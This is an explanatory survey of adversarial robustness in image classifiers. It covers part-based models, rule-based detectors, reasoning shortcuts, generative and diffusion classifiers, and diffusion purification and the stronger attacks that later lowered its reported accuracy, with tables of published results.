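The psychologist Irving Biederman proposed in 1987 that people recognise objects by dividing them into components and noting how these fit together. Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Recognizing Object by Components with Human Prior Knowledge Enhances Adversarial Robustness*, built a classifier called ROCK on this idea. It works in five steps:

1. A network labels every pixel as background or as a part of some category, such as "bird head" or "cat leg". It learns this from photographs on which people have outlined the parts.
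2. ROCK makes a separate map for each category, so one map contains only possible bird parts and another only possible cat parts.
3. For each part on a map, it keeps the largest connected region and discards the rest as probable mistakes.
4. It checks which of these regions touch. Each category has a list of parts that should touch; a bird's torso, for example, should touch its head and its legs.
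5. It scores every category and chooses the one with the highest score.

The score of category c is

S = Σᵣ Nᵣ · mᵣ · Pᵣ / Σᵣ Nᵣ

where both sums run over the category's rules. The term mᵣ is 1 if the two parts named in rule r touch and 0 if they don't. Pᵣ adds up the network's confidence over all the pixels of both parts. Nᵣ is the number of times the link occurs in the training images, which gives less weight to parts that are often hidden.

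Suppose a bird's head touches its torso in 800 training images and its torso touches its legs in 200. In a new photograph, the head and torso touch, with a total confidence of 300, but a branch hides the legs. The score for "bird" is (800 × 300 + 200 × 0)/1000 = 240. The network may also have marked a few stray pixels as cat head and cat torso, but if these regions don't touch, they add nothing to the score for "cat". To get the answer "cat", an attacker has to produce touching cat parts that score higher than the bird parts that still touch.

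Li, Wang and colleagues tested ROCK on Pascal-Part-C, a set of 8,609 photographs in ten categories. They compared it with three networks that classify the object as a whole, one of which has the same main layers as ROCK. The table gives accuracy on clean images and under AutoAttack. The last two columns give results with a strong form of adversarial training, which also perturbs the network's weights and averages them over the course of training.

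| Network | Clean, standard training | Attack, 1/255 | Clean, adversarial training | Attack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80.0% | 2.9% | 70.9% | 26.3% |
| Same layers as ROCK | 80.0% | 3.9% | 72.4% | 25.1% |
| ResNeXt-101 (larger) | 81.7% | 2.7% | 75.1% | 28.8% |
| ROCK | 80.7% | 23.3% | 73.4% | 31.7% |

With standard training, ROCK is far ahead at a budget of 1/255, only an eighth of the usual budget. At 2/255 its accuracy falls to 5.7%, and the other networks' accuracy falls to zero. Adversarial training makes a much larger difference than parts and rules do, and it narrows ROCK's lead to 3 to 7 points. ROCK keeps some of that lead in larger networks. A version built on ResNeXt-101 reached 33.1% at 8/255, with about the same clean accuracy as the ordinary ResNeXt-101.

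### Labels or rules?

ROCK differs from an ordinary classifier in several ways, so Li, Wang and colleagues removed its components one at a time and attacked each version with PGD. The first row below is for the whole-object network with the same layers.

| Version (standard training) | Clean | PGD, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|
| One label per image | 80.0% | 5.4% |
| Object outlines, no parts | 82.2% | 14.4% |
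| Part outlines, no rules | 84.8% | 19.4% |
| Part outlines and unweighted rules | 81.1% | 27.5% |
| Part outlines and weighted rules (ROCK) | 80.7% | 28.2% |

Outlining the whole object adds 9 points, though the outline shows only where the bird is, not where its head or wings are. Dividing the object into parts adds another 5 points, and the weighted rules add almost 9 more. But clean accuracy falls by about 4 points when the rules determine the answer. Li, Wang and colleagues suggest this happens because the network learns to outline parts without taking the rules into account.

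The gain from the rules is also the hardest to verify. Two regions either touch or they don't, so mᵣ has no usable gradient. The researchers therefore designed five adaptive attacks on the steps that do have a gradient. One tried to turn every pixel into background, and another gave the pixels random part labels. The most damaging attack at 1/255 left out the touching test and targeted the rest of the score, which reduced ROCK's accuracy to 28.2%. AutoAttack, using a gradient from the strongest of the five, lowered this to 23.3%.

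Black-box attacks didn't reveal the usual sign of a hidden gradient. At 2/255, ROCK's accuracy was 46.1% under RayS, an attack that uses only the classifier's final answers, and 5.7% under AutoAttack.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) nevertheless warn in *PartImageNet++ Dataset* that the step without a gradient could lead researchers to overestimate ROCK's robustness. Their warning is somewhat more credible because two of them, Xiao Li and Xiaolin Hu, also worked on ROCK. They do not measure how large the overestimate might be. Researchers could check by replacing the touching test with a smooth approximation and attacking the complete score. The objection applies less to the 5 points from part labels alone, because that version only adds up the network's confidence over the pixels.

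### Parts without rules

Sitawarin, Pongmala and colleagues (2022), in *Part-Based Models Improve Adversarial Robustness*, used parts in a system that has a gradient at every step. One network outlines the parts, and the system shrinks each part's map to a grid of four by four cells. A tiny second network then classifies the object from these grids, without access to the photograph itself. The two networks learn together by minimising

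(1 − c) · (classification loss) + c · (part-outlining loss)

where c, between 0 and 1, sets how much the part labels count. If c is 0, the architecture stays the same but the part labels have no effect.

The system was tested on 24,095 photographs in 11 broad categories, such as four-legged animals and reptiles. Without adversarial training, it classified 95.2% of clean images correctly and none under AutoAttack at 8/255. An ordinary ResNet-50 also scored 0.0% under attack. With adversarial training, the results were as follows.

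| Network (adversarial training) | Clean | AutoAttack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 74.7% | 37.7% |
| Part-based, without part labels | 76.9% | 39.6% |
| Part-based, with part labels | 85.6% | 39.4% |

The part labels raised clean accuracy by almost 9 points but did not raise accuracy under attack. Labels that outlined only the whole object raised clean accuracy to 83.5%, so most of the benefit again came from showing the network where the object is.

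An engineer can give up some of this clean accuracy for robustness. TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, penalises any difference between the network's output on an image and its output on an attacked copy, and the weight of the penalty sets the balance between clean accuracy and robustness. When Sitawarin and colleagues chose a weight that kept clean accuracy near 91%, the part-based network had 19.8% robust accuracy, while the ResNet-50 had hardly any resistance, at 7.7%. With a heavier penalty, both networks had 83.4% clean accuracy, and robust accuracy was 38.0% for the part-based network and 31.2% for the ResNet-50. The part-based network's lead of about 7 points at this setting is similar to ROCK's lead over the network with the same layers.

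Two tests support these figures. When the researchers raised the budget to 32/255, accuracy fell to 1.1%, as it should if the gradient is usable. They also tried attacks that first fool the part-outlining network and then the whole system, but these were all weaker than AutoAttack.

Part labels also reduced the networks' reliance on backgrounds. Sitawarin and colleagues trained networks in the standard way and tested them on objects pasted onto backgrounds from other categories. The part-based network classified 65.1% correctly, compared with 58.6% for the ResNet-50. The group labels for Waterbirds produced a larger gain, but someone had to identify the shortcut first. Outlining an object marks everything outside it as irrelevant, so it can weaken a background shortcut that nobody has noticed.

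### Part labels for all of ImageNet

Both systems learned from small collections, because few photographs come with outlined parts. Li, Liu and colleagues therefore produced PartImageNet++, which has 100 such photographs for each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories and 406,364 outlined parts in total. The researchers reused existing outlines for 90 categories, and 50 annotators spent about 8,000 hours on the remaining 910, or roughly five minutes per photograph. At that rate, annotating all 1.3 million of ImageNet's training images would take more than 110,000 hours.

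The researchers consulted Wikidata, an open database, to decide what counted as a part, and asked volunteers when it had no suitable list. A hammer has a handle and a head, but a flatworm has no obvious parts, so they treated the whole animal as a single part.

The researchers trained a network on these photographs and used it to outline parts in the rest of ImageNet's training set. They then added small extra layers to a ResNet-50 at three depths and trained these to predict the outlines while the main network learned to classify. After training, they discarded the extra layers, leaving an ordinary ResNet-50. It has no rules and no step that blocks the gradient, so AutoAttack can test it directly. If its robustness improves, the part labels must have changed the features it learned.

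The improvement was small. The table compares two networks with the same adversarial training, for which the attacks had an L-infinity budget of 4/255.

| Test on ImageNet | Without part labels | With part labels |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 67.1% | 67.8% |
| L-infinity, 4/255 | 38.1% | 39.1% |
| L-infinity, 8/255 | 12.6% | 13.6% |
| L2, budget 2 | 21.6% | 24.3% |
| L1 (sum of all changes), budget 75 | 5.0% | 6.2% |

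The researchers attacked 10,000 test images, so a figure near 39% is uncertain by about one percentage point either way. The average over the four attacks, which rose from 19.3% to 20.8%, is therefore better evidence than any single result. The largest gain was against L2 changes, which the network had not been trained on, so the benefit extends beyond the attack used in training. But the improved training recipe mattered at least as much. Even without part labels, the researchers' network scored 38.1% at 4/255, compared with 36.6% for the best of five earlier ResNet-50s.

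Dividing objects into parts did matter this time. A network trained with outlines of whole objects scored 37.3% at 4/255, slightly below the network trained without any outlines. When the researchers left out the machine-made outlines and used only those from the 100,000 hand-annotated photographs, accuracy at 4/255 dropped to 33.0%, perhaps because the network overfitted to those photographs.

Smaller experiments suggest that machines can do much of the labelling. Sitawarin and colleagues replaced 90% of their hand-drawn outlines with machine-made ones and got almost the same accuracy. Li, Wang and colleagues kept only ten outlined photographs for each of 50 of the 125 categories in a set, and ROCK's accuracy at a budget of 0.5/255 fell from 31.3% to 29.6%.

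### Rules that connect several detectors

The useful knowledge about road signs is in the traffic regulations, and designers can write it down without outlining anything in images. Gürel, Qi and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks*, combined a road-sign network with separate detectors for properties such as shape and content. "A stop sign is an octagon" is a preventive rule, because it rules out the answer "stop" when there is no octagon. A permissive rule supports an answer when a property is present, such as "if the sign has the word STOP on it, it is a stop sign".

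Each rule has a weight, which the system learns from examples. For each possible answer, the system adds up the weights of the rules that the answer satisfies, plus the weight of the main network if that network gives the same answer. The probability of an answer is proportional to e raised to this total.

Suppose the main network has a weight of 2 and the octagon rule a weight of 3. An attacker alters a rectangular speed-limit sign so that the main network answers "stop", but the shape detector finds no octagon. The answer "stop" gets 2 points for agreeing with the main network. The answer "not stop" gets 3, because a sign that isn't a stop sign cannot break the octagon rule. The probability of "stop" is

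e² / (e² + e³) ≈ 0.27

and the system corrects the error.

If the attacker instead alters a real stop sign so that the main network answers "not stop", the octagon rule doesn't help, because both answers satisfy it. "Not stop" wins by 5 points to 3. Adding the permissive rule about the word STOP, also with a weight of 3, gives "stop" 6 points against 5 and raises its probability to 0.73. The system therefore needs both kinds of rule.

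Gürel and colleagues prove that many mediocre detectors can make up for a main network that fails under attack. In a simplified case, the main network is always right on clean images and always wrong on attacked ones, and there are n detectors of each kind. Let t be how often a detector gives a correct signal and f how often it gives a false one. The system's accuracy, averaged over clean and attacked images, is then at least

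1 − exp( −2n(t − f)² )

With five detectors of each kind, t = 0.8 and f = 0.2, this is 97%. The proof assumes that the detectors make mistakes independently given the true label. That is plausible for random errors, but an attacker who targets all the detectors would try to make them fail together.

In the experiments, the rules helped against several kinds of change. The researchers used 12 types of German road sign, but replaced the German stop sign with the American one for the physical attacks, which alter the sign's surface.

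| Test | Standard network | With detectors and rules |
|---|---|---|
| Clean German signs | 99.4% | 98.3% |
| L-infinity attack, 8/255 | 43.1% | 71.8% |
| L-infinity attack, 32/255 | 3.6% | 26.1% |
| Strong adversarial fog | 34.2% | 62.8% |
| Physical attacks on stop signs | 5.0% | 87.5% |

Under attacks with a budget of 8/255, adding the rules to the standard network worked as well as adversarial training with that budget (71.8% accuracy), and clean accuracy was higher, at 98.3% rather than 93.7%. Combining the two gave 81.6% under attack. The rules also protected against fog, though nobody designed the octagon rule for that purpose. The result for physical attacks is less precise, because the accuracies move in steps of 2.5 points, so the test probably used about 40 images.

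However, the attacks were weaker than they may appear. In the white-box tests, the attacker followed only the main network's gradient, so the changes weren't designed to fool the detectors. The black-box tests included attacks on an imitation of the whole system, but an adaptive attacker would also use the detectors' own gradients. The table measures how well an attack on one network carries over to the others, and the system's true robust accuracy could be much lower.

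Rules can also enter through the training objective. Melacci, Ciravegna and colleagues (2021), in *Domain Knowledge Alleviates Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Label Classifiers*, studied networks that may give one image several labels, such as "cat" and "animal". They turned logical rules into constraints on these labels. A simple constraint for "every cat is an animal" is the penalty

p(cat) · (1 − p(animal))

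where p is the probability that the network gives to a label. The penalty doesn't depend on the correct answer, so it can also apply to unlabelled images. In use, the system can reject an image if its labels contradict one another. If an attack raises "cat" to 0.9 on a photograph of a truck and leaves "animal" at 0.1, the penalty is 0.81, compared with 0.045 for a real cat with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.95. Melacci and colleagues found that such constraints help to detect adversarial examples, especially when the attacker doesn't know the rules. An attacker who does know them can raise "animal" as well.

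### Right answers from wrong symbols

A network can satisfy every rule without having learned what the symbols in the rules mean. Suppose it reads two handwritten digits, and a fixed rule adds its readings. The training labels give only the sum, and the training set contains just four combinations of digits.

| Digits shown | Label | Correct reading | Wrong reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 3 | 1 + 2 | 2 + 1 |
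| 1 and 4 | 5 | 1 + 4 | 2 + 3 |
| 3 and 2 | 5 | 3 + 2 | 4 + 1 |
| 3 and 4 | 7 | 3 + 4 | 4 + 3 |

In the last column, the network reads every 1 as 2, every 2 as 1, every 3 as 4 and every 4 as 3. All four sums are still correct, so the loss is zero and training changes nothing. But if the network is given a 1 and a 3, it reads them as 2 and 4 and answers 6.

This happens because every training pair combines an odd digit with an even one. If the network reads each odd digit as t too high and each even digit as t too low, the errors cancel. With readings limited to 0 to 9, t can be −1, 0, 1 or 2, and only t = 0 is correct. More examples of the same four pairs would not rule out the wrong values, but one new kind of example, two 1s with the label 2, would. It forces the network to read 1 as 1, which determines how it must read the other digits.

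Marconato, Teso and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, call such solutions reasoning shortcuts. In their example, a car must stop for pedestrians and for red lights. Since both lead to the same action, a network can confuse the two and still make every training decision correctly. The confusion becomes dangerous if engineers reuse the network in an ambulance that may pass red lights in an emergency. Whether a reasoning shortcut exists depends on the rules, the data, the architecture and the training objective.

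The most direct remedy is to label some of the symbols. People outlined the bird heads in ROCK's training images, which makes it harder for ROCK to use "bird head" for something else. But these labels took the PartImageNet++ annotators 8,000 hours. A later method, from *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024), combines several networks that all fit the training data but with different readings. In the digit example, averaging the four possible readings would make the digit 1 equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or 3. The system still couldn't read the digit, but its low confidence would warn the user.

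## Learning what inputs look like instead of only their labels

People have to supply part outlines and traffic rules, but a network could learn from its training images what a typical bird or cat looks like. Standard training doesn't require this, because a network can tell birds from cats without learning what either typically looks like.

### Confident answers about static

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, started with images made of random pixels. In each round, they altered the images at random and kept, for each category, the image to which a trained network gave the highest probability of belonging to it. With a network for handwritten digits, fewer than 50 rounds produced images that look like television static but that the network labelled as digits with 99.99% confidence.

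AlexNet was harder to fool with static. After 20,000 rounds, the median confidence across ImageNet's thousand categories was only 21.59%, although 45 categories had an image that AlexNet classified with at least 99% confidence. The researchers then switched to a method that draws regular patterns, and the median rose to 88.11% within 5,000 rounds. People would not recognise these pictures either, but many contain some detail of the category. The "baseball", for example, has red stitching on a white background.

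The obvious remedy, retraining the network with an added category for fooling images, had mixed results. For digits, 15 rounds of retraining did not help, because the researchers could always breed new images that fooled the latest network. For ImageNet, the network's median confidence in newly bred images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures, drawn with the same method, into the new category. It had learned to recognise the style of the drawing method, which carries little information about what real objects look like.

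The way a classifier computes probabilities helps to explain these errors. It turns its scores f₁, f₂, … into

p(k | x) = e^(fₖ(x)) / Σⱼ e^(fⱼ(x))

These probabilities add up to 1 for every input, including static, so they show only how likely each category is relative to the others. The loss is computed only on training images, so it never penalises a confident answer on other inputs. Such a classifier is called discriminative because it learns p(y | x), the probability of a label given the input, but not p(x), the probability of encountering that input.

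Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that the confidence of a ReLU network even grows with distance. Multiply an input x by a larger and larger number α. The network is linear within each of finitely many regions, and each region is convex, so a straight line that leaves a region never returns to it. From some point on, the line therefore stays in one region, where the score of category k is

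fₖ(αx) = α(vₖ · x) + aₖ

Here vₖ and aₖ are the weights and the constant for that region. As α grows, the score of the category with the largest vₖ · x increases relative to the others at a constant rate, so its probability tends to 100%. For two categories with equal constants and slopes vₖ · x of 0.5 and 0.3, the confidence is 55% at α = 1 and 99.995% at α = 50.

Pixel values have a limited range, so the theorem does not apply directly to images. In experiments, however, a CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 82.5% on smoothed noise, compared with 94.9% on test photographs. When Hein and colleagues altered the noise to raise the network's confidence, it reached 100%. They then trained a network to give all ten categories equal probability on noise, which they altered in the same way at every training step. Its confidence on altered noise was 11.2%, close to the minimum of 10%,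 and it classified CIFAR-10 photographs as accurately as the ordinary network. But the training did not lower its confidence on photographs of unfamiliar objects from CIFAR-100, which averaged 76.4% for both networks.

### Classifying with Bayes' rule

One can write the probability of meeting image x together with label y in two ways, as p(y | x) · p(x) or as p(x | y) · p(y). Setting them equal and dividing by p(x) gives Bayes' rule:

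p(y | x) = p(x | y) · p(y) / p(x), where p(x) = Σ p(x | y′) · p(y′) over all labels y′

A generative classifier learns what inputs with each label look like, p(x | y), and chooses the label y that maximizes p(x | y) · p(y).

Learning what inputs look like doesn't by itself prevent confident answers about static. Suppose cats and dogs are equally common, and a photograph has a probability of 10⁻³ under "cat" and 10⁻⁵ under "dog", though real values are far smaller. A patch of static has probabilities of 10⁻¹² and 10⁻¹⁴. The classifier answers "cat" with 99% confidence in both cases. But the overall probability of the input, p(x), is a billion times smaller for the static, so the system could reject it on that basis. Nguyen and colleagues suggested this safeguard in 2014, when generative models could not yet handle data like ImageNet.

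Later models could estimate p(x), the probability of an input x, but it did not reliably flag unfamiliar inputs. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) concluded that these probabilities alone cannot identify inputs like those in the training set. The models it tested seemed to capture low-level pixel statistics rather than the content of the picture.

Diffusion models, the technique behind many image generators, made generative classifiers practical for photographs. A diffusion model learns to predict the noise that someone has added to an image, and it can take a label as a hint. To classify an image:

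1. Add random noise ε of a known strength t to the image, which gives a noisy image xₜ.
2. For every label y, let the model predict the noise from xₜ, t and y.
3. Measure the squared difference between the prediction and ε.
4. Repeat with other noise and other strengths, and average the errors for each label.
5. Choose the label with the smallest average error.

The hint "dog" should make the noise easier to predict if there is a dog underneath it. The mathematical reason is that the model's average error E(y) sets a lower limit on the logarithm of p(x | y):

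log p(x | y) ≥ C − E(y)

where C is a constant. If the two sides are nearly equal and all labels are equally common, Bayes' rule becomes

p(y | x) ≈ e^(−E(y)) / Σ e^(−E(y′))

With errors of 12 for "dog" and 14 for "cat", the probability of "dog" is 88%.

### Shortcuts lose much of their pull

A discriminative classifier can stop learning once it can predict the label from the water behind a bird, but a model that has to account for the whole image must also account for the bird. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) tests whether this makes a difference on five data sets. For Waterbirds and CelebA, the hard test is the group on which the classifier does worst. The task in CelebA is to recognise blond hair, and few of the blond people are men. Camelyon contains microscope images from three hospitals for training and from a fourth for testing. FMoW consists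 of satellite images, and its hard test is the region with the worst results in a later period. In CivilComments, the classifier has to label online comments as toxic or not, and the groups are defined by the people the comments mention. For text, the paper uses a language model that is given the label and then predicts the comment word by word.

| Data set | Ordinary accuracy, standard | Ordinary accuracy, generative | Hard test, standard | Hard test, generative |
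|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 96.8% | 32.2% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | 92.4% | 91.2% | 50.5% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon | 95.2% | 98.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW | 51.1% | 62.8% | 27.5% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments | 90.6% | 79.8% | 53.3% | 61.4% |

The generative classifiers did better on every hard test, and training them did not require identifying the shortcut. Their gains on CelebA and CivilComments are less impressive than they look, because a simple change to discriminative training also helped there. Giving both classes equal weight raised hard-test accuracy to 68.9% and 58.1% respectively, with ordinary accuracy above 90%. Equal weighting brought no improvement on Waterbirds and Camelyon.

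Li, Kumar and Pathak trained all the classifiers in the table from scratch, whereas engineers usually start from a pretrained network. In a separate test on CelebA, they fine-tuned a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. It did better than one trained from scratch but closed little of the gap to the generative classifier. Pretraining seems to matter more on Waterbirds. Sagawa and colleagues started from ImageNet weights, and their standard network reached 60.0% accuracy in the worst group, almost twice the figure in the table. With group labels, they reached 86.0%, which is better than the generative classifier. This comparison is rough because the two teams chose their settings differently.

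The image classifiers also relied partly on outside data, because they worked on images compressed by a model trained on other pictures. When the researchers replaced that model with a simple compressor fitted only to each training set, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 79.4% to 61.7%, but accuracy at the unseen hospital rose from 90.8% to 93.8%.

Two further experiments suggest that much of the gain comes from the training objective itself. On CivilComments, the researchers measured how strongly individual examples pushed on the network's weights. The push from examples that fit the shortcut soon vanished in the discriminative network, as gradient starvation predicts, but remained and even grew slightly in the generative one. The researchers also trained the same language model in three ways. Worst-group accuracy was 35.7% when the model predicted only the label, 35.4% when it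 predicted the comment and then the label, and 61.4% when it was given the label and predicted the comment from it. Learning to predict the text therefore helped only when the network learned how the text depends on the label.

The result fits poorly with the claim that missing prior knowledge causes shortcuts. The generative classifier has a different inductive bias, but its designers didn't build in any facts about birds or backgrounds. It also takes a lot of computation. To choose between two labels, Li, Kumar and Pathak ran the diffusion model 200 times per image, which they call impractical at present.

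### When the generative classifier loses

An artificial example shows which kind of feature the generative classifier relies on most. The label y is +1 or −1. A core feature equals y plus random noise with standard deviation σ = 0.15. A spurious feature equals y · B in 90% of examples and −y · B in the other 10%, where B sets how prominent this shortcut is. Another 1,024 features contain only noise.

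The generative classifier here is linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which describes each class as a bell-shaped cloud of points. In this example the features are independent within a class, so with enough data LDA gives each feature the weight

(difference between the two class averages) / (variance within a class)

The core feature's weight is 2/0.15², or about 89. For the spurious feature with B = 1, the class averages are 0.8 and −0.8 and the variance is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, so its weight is 1.6/0.36, or about 4.4. The spurious feature therefore has almost no effect on LDA's predictions. With σ = 0.6, the core feature's weight drops to 5.6, only slightly more than the spurious feature's. When the spurious feature is misleading, the two features then favor opposite classes with similar weights, and the classifier is right in only about 63% of those cases.

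Li, Kumar and Pathak compared LDA with logistic regression, its discriminative counterpart. With σ = 0.15, logistic regression relied on the shortcut until it had thousands of training examples, while LDA gave the shortcut almost no weight after 16 examples. With σ = 0.6, LDA did worse than logistic regression whether or not the shortcut held.

Which method does better also depends on the strength of the noise in the other features. LDA does better when the noise is strong, because logistic regression uses it to memorise its training examples, and logistic regression does better when the noise is weak. At intermediate noise levels, logistic regression is more accurate on ordinary data and LDA is more accurate where the shortcut fails. Results on CelebA and CivilComments follow this pattern.

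LDA thus relies most on whichever feature predicts the label most consistently, which helps only if that is the core feature. If the shortcut in the example held 99.9% of the time, its weight would be about 500, and LDA would classify inputs by the shortcut.

### Generative classifiers under attack

A generative classifier learns what each class looks like, so an attacker who wants it to call a 3 an 8 should have to make the image look more like an 8. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) found something close to this on handwritten digits. In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, they trained a separate model of each digit and classified new images by how well each model fit them. They tried many attacks, including one designed for their own system, and most of the successful ones moved the image towards the point where a person would also hesitate between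 the two digits.

In *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) trained robust generative classifiers for digits, but found that the robustness broke down completely on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. They also proved that even a nearly optimal generative classifier cannot guarantee that attacked inputs will be detectable. In *Score-Based Generative Classifiers*, Zimmermann, Schott and colleagues (2021) built a classifier from a close relative of diffusion models. It classified CIFAR-10 accurately but remained vulnerable to attack. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023) tested that classifier in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* and measured 95.04% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy at an attack budget of 8/255.

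A classifier that compares denoising errors did better in the same tests, with 93.55% accuracy on clean images and 35.94% under AutoAttack at 8/255, without any training on attacks. Its accuracy under attack is far higher than an ordinary network's, but about half the 70.90% of the best adversarially trained network in the comparison. Chen and colleagues also calculated that an optimal diffusion model would reach 100%. However, their optimal model minimizes error on the test images as well as the training images, so it in effect has access to the right answers, and the 100% does not show what a model could learn from training data alone.

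### Cleaning the image first

A diffusion model can also protect an existing classifier. DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues introduced in 2022, adds noise to the input to drown out the attacker's changes, removes the noise with a diffusion model, and passes the result to the classifier. According to *DiffAttack* (2023), adding more noise lowers accuracy on clean images because the diffusion model reconstructs them less faithfully, and a moderate amount gives the best accuracy on attacked images.

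DiffPure's first published robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 71.29%. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) questioned whether attacks developed for other defences were suitable for testing it. The purifier applies a large network many times in a row, so computing the exact gradient takes a lot of memory, and early tests used approximations. The purifier also draws new random noise on every run, so Chen and colleagues averaged exact gradients over several runs. Their attack reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy to 44.53%.

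*DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that randomness also makes a single trial misleading. Suppose the system misclassifies an attacked image on one run in ten. A test with one run will usually count this as a success for the defence, but an attacker who submits the image ten times has a 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, chance of getting through. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) therefore counted an image as safe only if all ten runs gave the right answer. It also corrected errors in earlier programs for computing the gradient.

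| Test of DiffPure on CIFAR-10 | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| First published figure, 8/255 | 71.29% |
| Chen and colleagues, exact gradients, 8/255 | 44.53% |
| Kassis and colleagues, all of ten runs right, 8/255 | 17.19% |
| Kassis and colleagues, majority of ten runs right, 8/255 | 39.45% |
| Kassis and colleagues, smooth changes, majority of 128 runs right | 3.13% |

The last row shows a different kind of attack. It changes neighbouring pixels together, so added noise does not mask the changes, and it limits them by a measure of visible similarity instead of capping the change to each pixel. Adversarial training does not stop this attack either. An adversarially trained network's accuracy fell to 0.78%.

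Researchers disagree about why purification fails. Chen and colleagues observed that the purified image still shows the right object but keeps some of the perturbation, and they blame the ordinary classifier that labels it. Kassis and colleagues blame the purifier, which is itself a neural network. They prove that an attacker who follows the gradient through the whole system steers the diffusion model towards images that the classifier gets wrong. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) also let the attacker know the random noise, and concluded that purifiers are robust mainly because of randomness and have little ability to remove the perturbation. If that is right, purifiers depend less on knowledge of natural images than their designers intended.

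These results also bear on the highest score for a diffusion classifier. Chen and colleagues added a step that first changes the image, by at most 8/255 per pixel, to make it more probable under the model. This raised robust accuracy from 35.94% to 75.67%, more than adversarial training achieved. But the step is a form of purification, and the attack approximated its gradient by treating the step as if it returned the image unchanged. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds that this approximation works poorly against diffusion purifiers because they alter even clean images considerably. In the classifier's favour, its changes are small, and in a shortened version where the researchers could compute the exact gradient, the result was almost the same (69.53% compared with 69.92%). The 35.94% is still the safer figure, because AutoAttack can test the plain classifier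 directly.

### Purification in 2025 and 2026

The scores of some newer purifiers have fallen sharply in the same way. MimicDiffusion builds a new image from pure noise and uses the input only as a guide. Its reported robust accuracy was 92.67%, but this was measured without computing the gradient through the guidance. When Kassis and colleagues included that gradient, accuracy fell to 25.78% by majority vote and to 2.73% when every run had to be right.

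Thorough tests still require a lot of computation. *Keep It Real* (2025) attacked a weakened purifier with only nine steps and reduced its worst-case accuracy to 14.1%, but the attack processed just 16 images per day on a powerful graphics processor. *NADD* (2026) tests its new purifier on 512 images and approximates the exact gradient with a shortened purification process. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) computes exact gradients with less memory and notes that purifiers are particularly vulnerable to attacks that use them.

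*TARO* (2026) confirms that two standard purifiers have 0.0% accuracy under the smooth attack and reports that its own method does substantially better. Such a result may not hold against later attacks. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026), which tests purifiers on web pages that AI agents read, continuing the attack on 20 pages lowered one purifier's accuracy by another 15 points and a second purifier's by 2.5.

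Diffusion models have been more dependable as a training aid. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) observes that the competitive entries on RobustBench, a public ranking of defences, all rely on adversarial training. Diffusion models supply extra images for this training, and the paper shows that their internal features can provide an additional training signal. The trained classifier then runs without a diffusion model, so users avoid the extra computation and testers avoid the difficult gradients that a diffusion model would introduce.

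### Priors over weights

Bayesian neural networks express prior knowledge as a probability distribution over possible weights. After training, they keep a range of plausible weights instead of a single set and average the resulting predictions. Uncertainty is high when those predictions disagree, and several researchers hoped that this would expose adversarial examples or even make attacks fail. In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) re-examined the published evidence and found programming errors that had weakened the attacks. For one type of Bayesian network on handwritten digits, correcting the errors lowered accuracy under PGD from 97.0% to 2.19%. In their own tests on CIFAR-10, three kinds of Bayesian network kept between 4.2% and 5.3% accuracy under PGD, compared with 4.7% for an ordinary network. Uncertainty did not expose the attacks either, since it was often lower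 for attacked images than for clean ones. A prior over weights contains little or nothing about which changes to a photograph should matter.

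## Building in features of biological vision

People can recognise a truck in a picture with faint adversarial noise, even though nobody has trained them on such pictures. This is perhaps the most intuitive reason to think that networks fail because they lack prior knowledge. The brain also learns from examples, so whatever it has that AlexNet lacks should be enough to prevent mistaking the truck for an ostrich, and engineers could try to copy it.

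The argument shows that a robust system can exist, but not that its robustness is inborn, since adults have had decades of visual experience. Children are a better comparison because they have had less. Vlad Ayzenberg and colleagues tested 3- to 5-year-olds against current vision models, and according to Temple University (2025), the children outperformed all of them except those with more visual experience than a person could ever have. Ayzenberg concludes that human vision needs far less data than the models do, as one would expect if it starts with useful structure. But on this task, enough data seems to have made up for whatever structure the models lacked.

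### Small changes that sway people

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) observe in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* that even clearly visible attack noise does not fool people under natural viewing conditions. But altered images can affect people's judgements under less natural conditions. In 2018, Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues altered images to fool several networks at once and showed them to people for less than a tenth of a second. The changes influenced which of two categories people chose. In 2023, Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues showed people two altered versions of the same picture with no time limit and asked, for example, which one looked more like a cat. People picked the version altered towards "cat" more often than chance, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 steps on the 256-step scale.

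The second effect is a slight bias in a forced choice, and people could still name the object correctly. But it suggests that human vision registers some of the patterns that mislead networks, which fits the proposal that many brittle features are familiar to us.

Neither experiment measures human robust accuracy. An attacker can compute a network's gradient but not a brain's, so the attacks used on people were designed for networks. Networks also look much more robust when the attacker has to design the attack on a substitute model. No one knows how people would fare against an attack designed with full knowledge of their visual system.

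### Texture, shape and silhouettes

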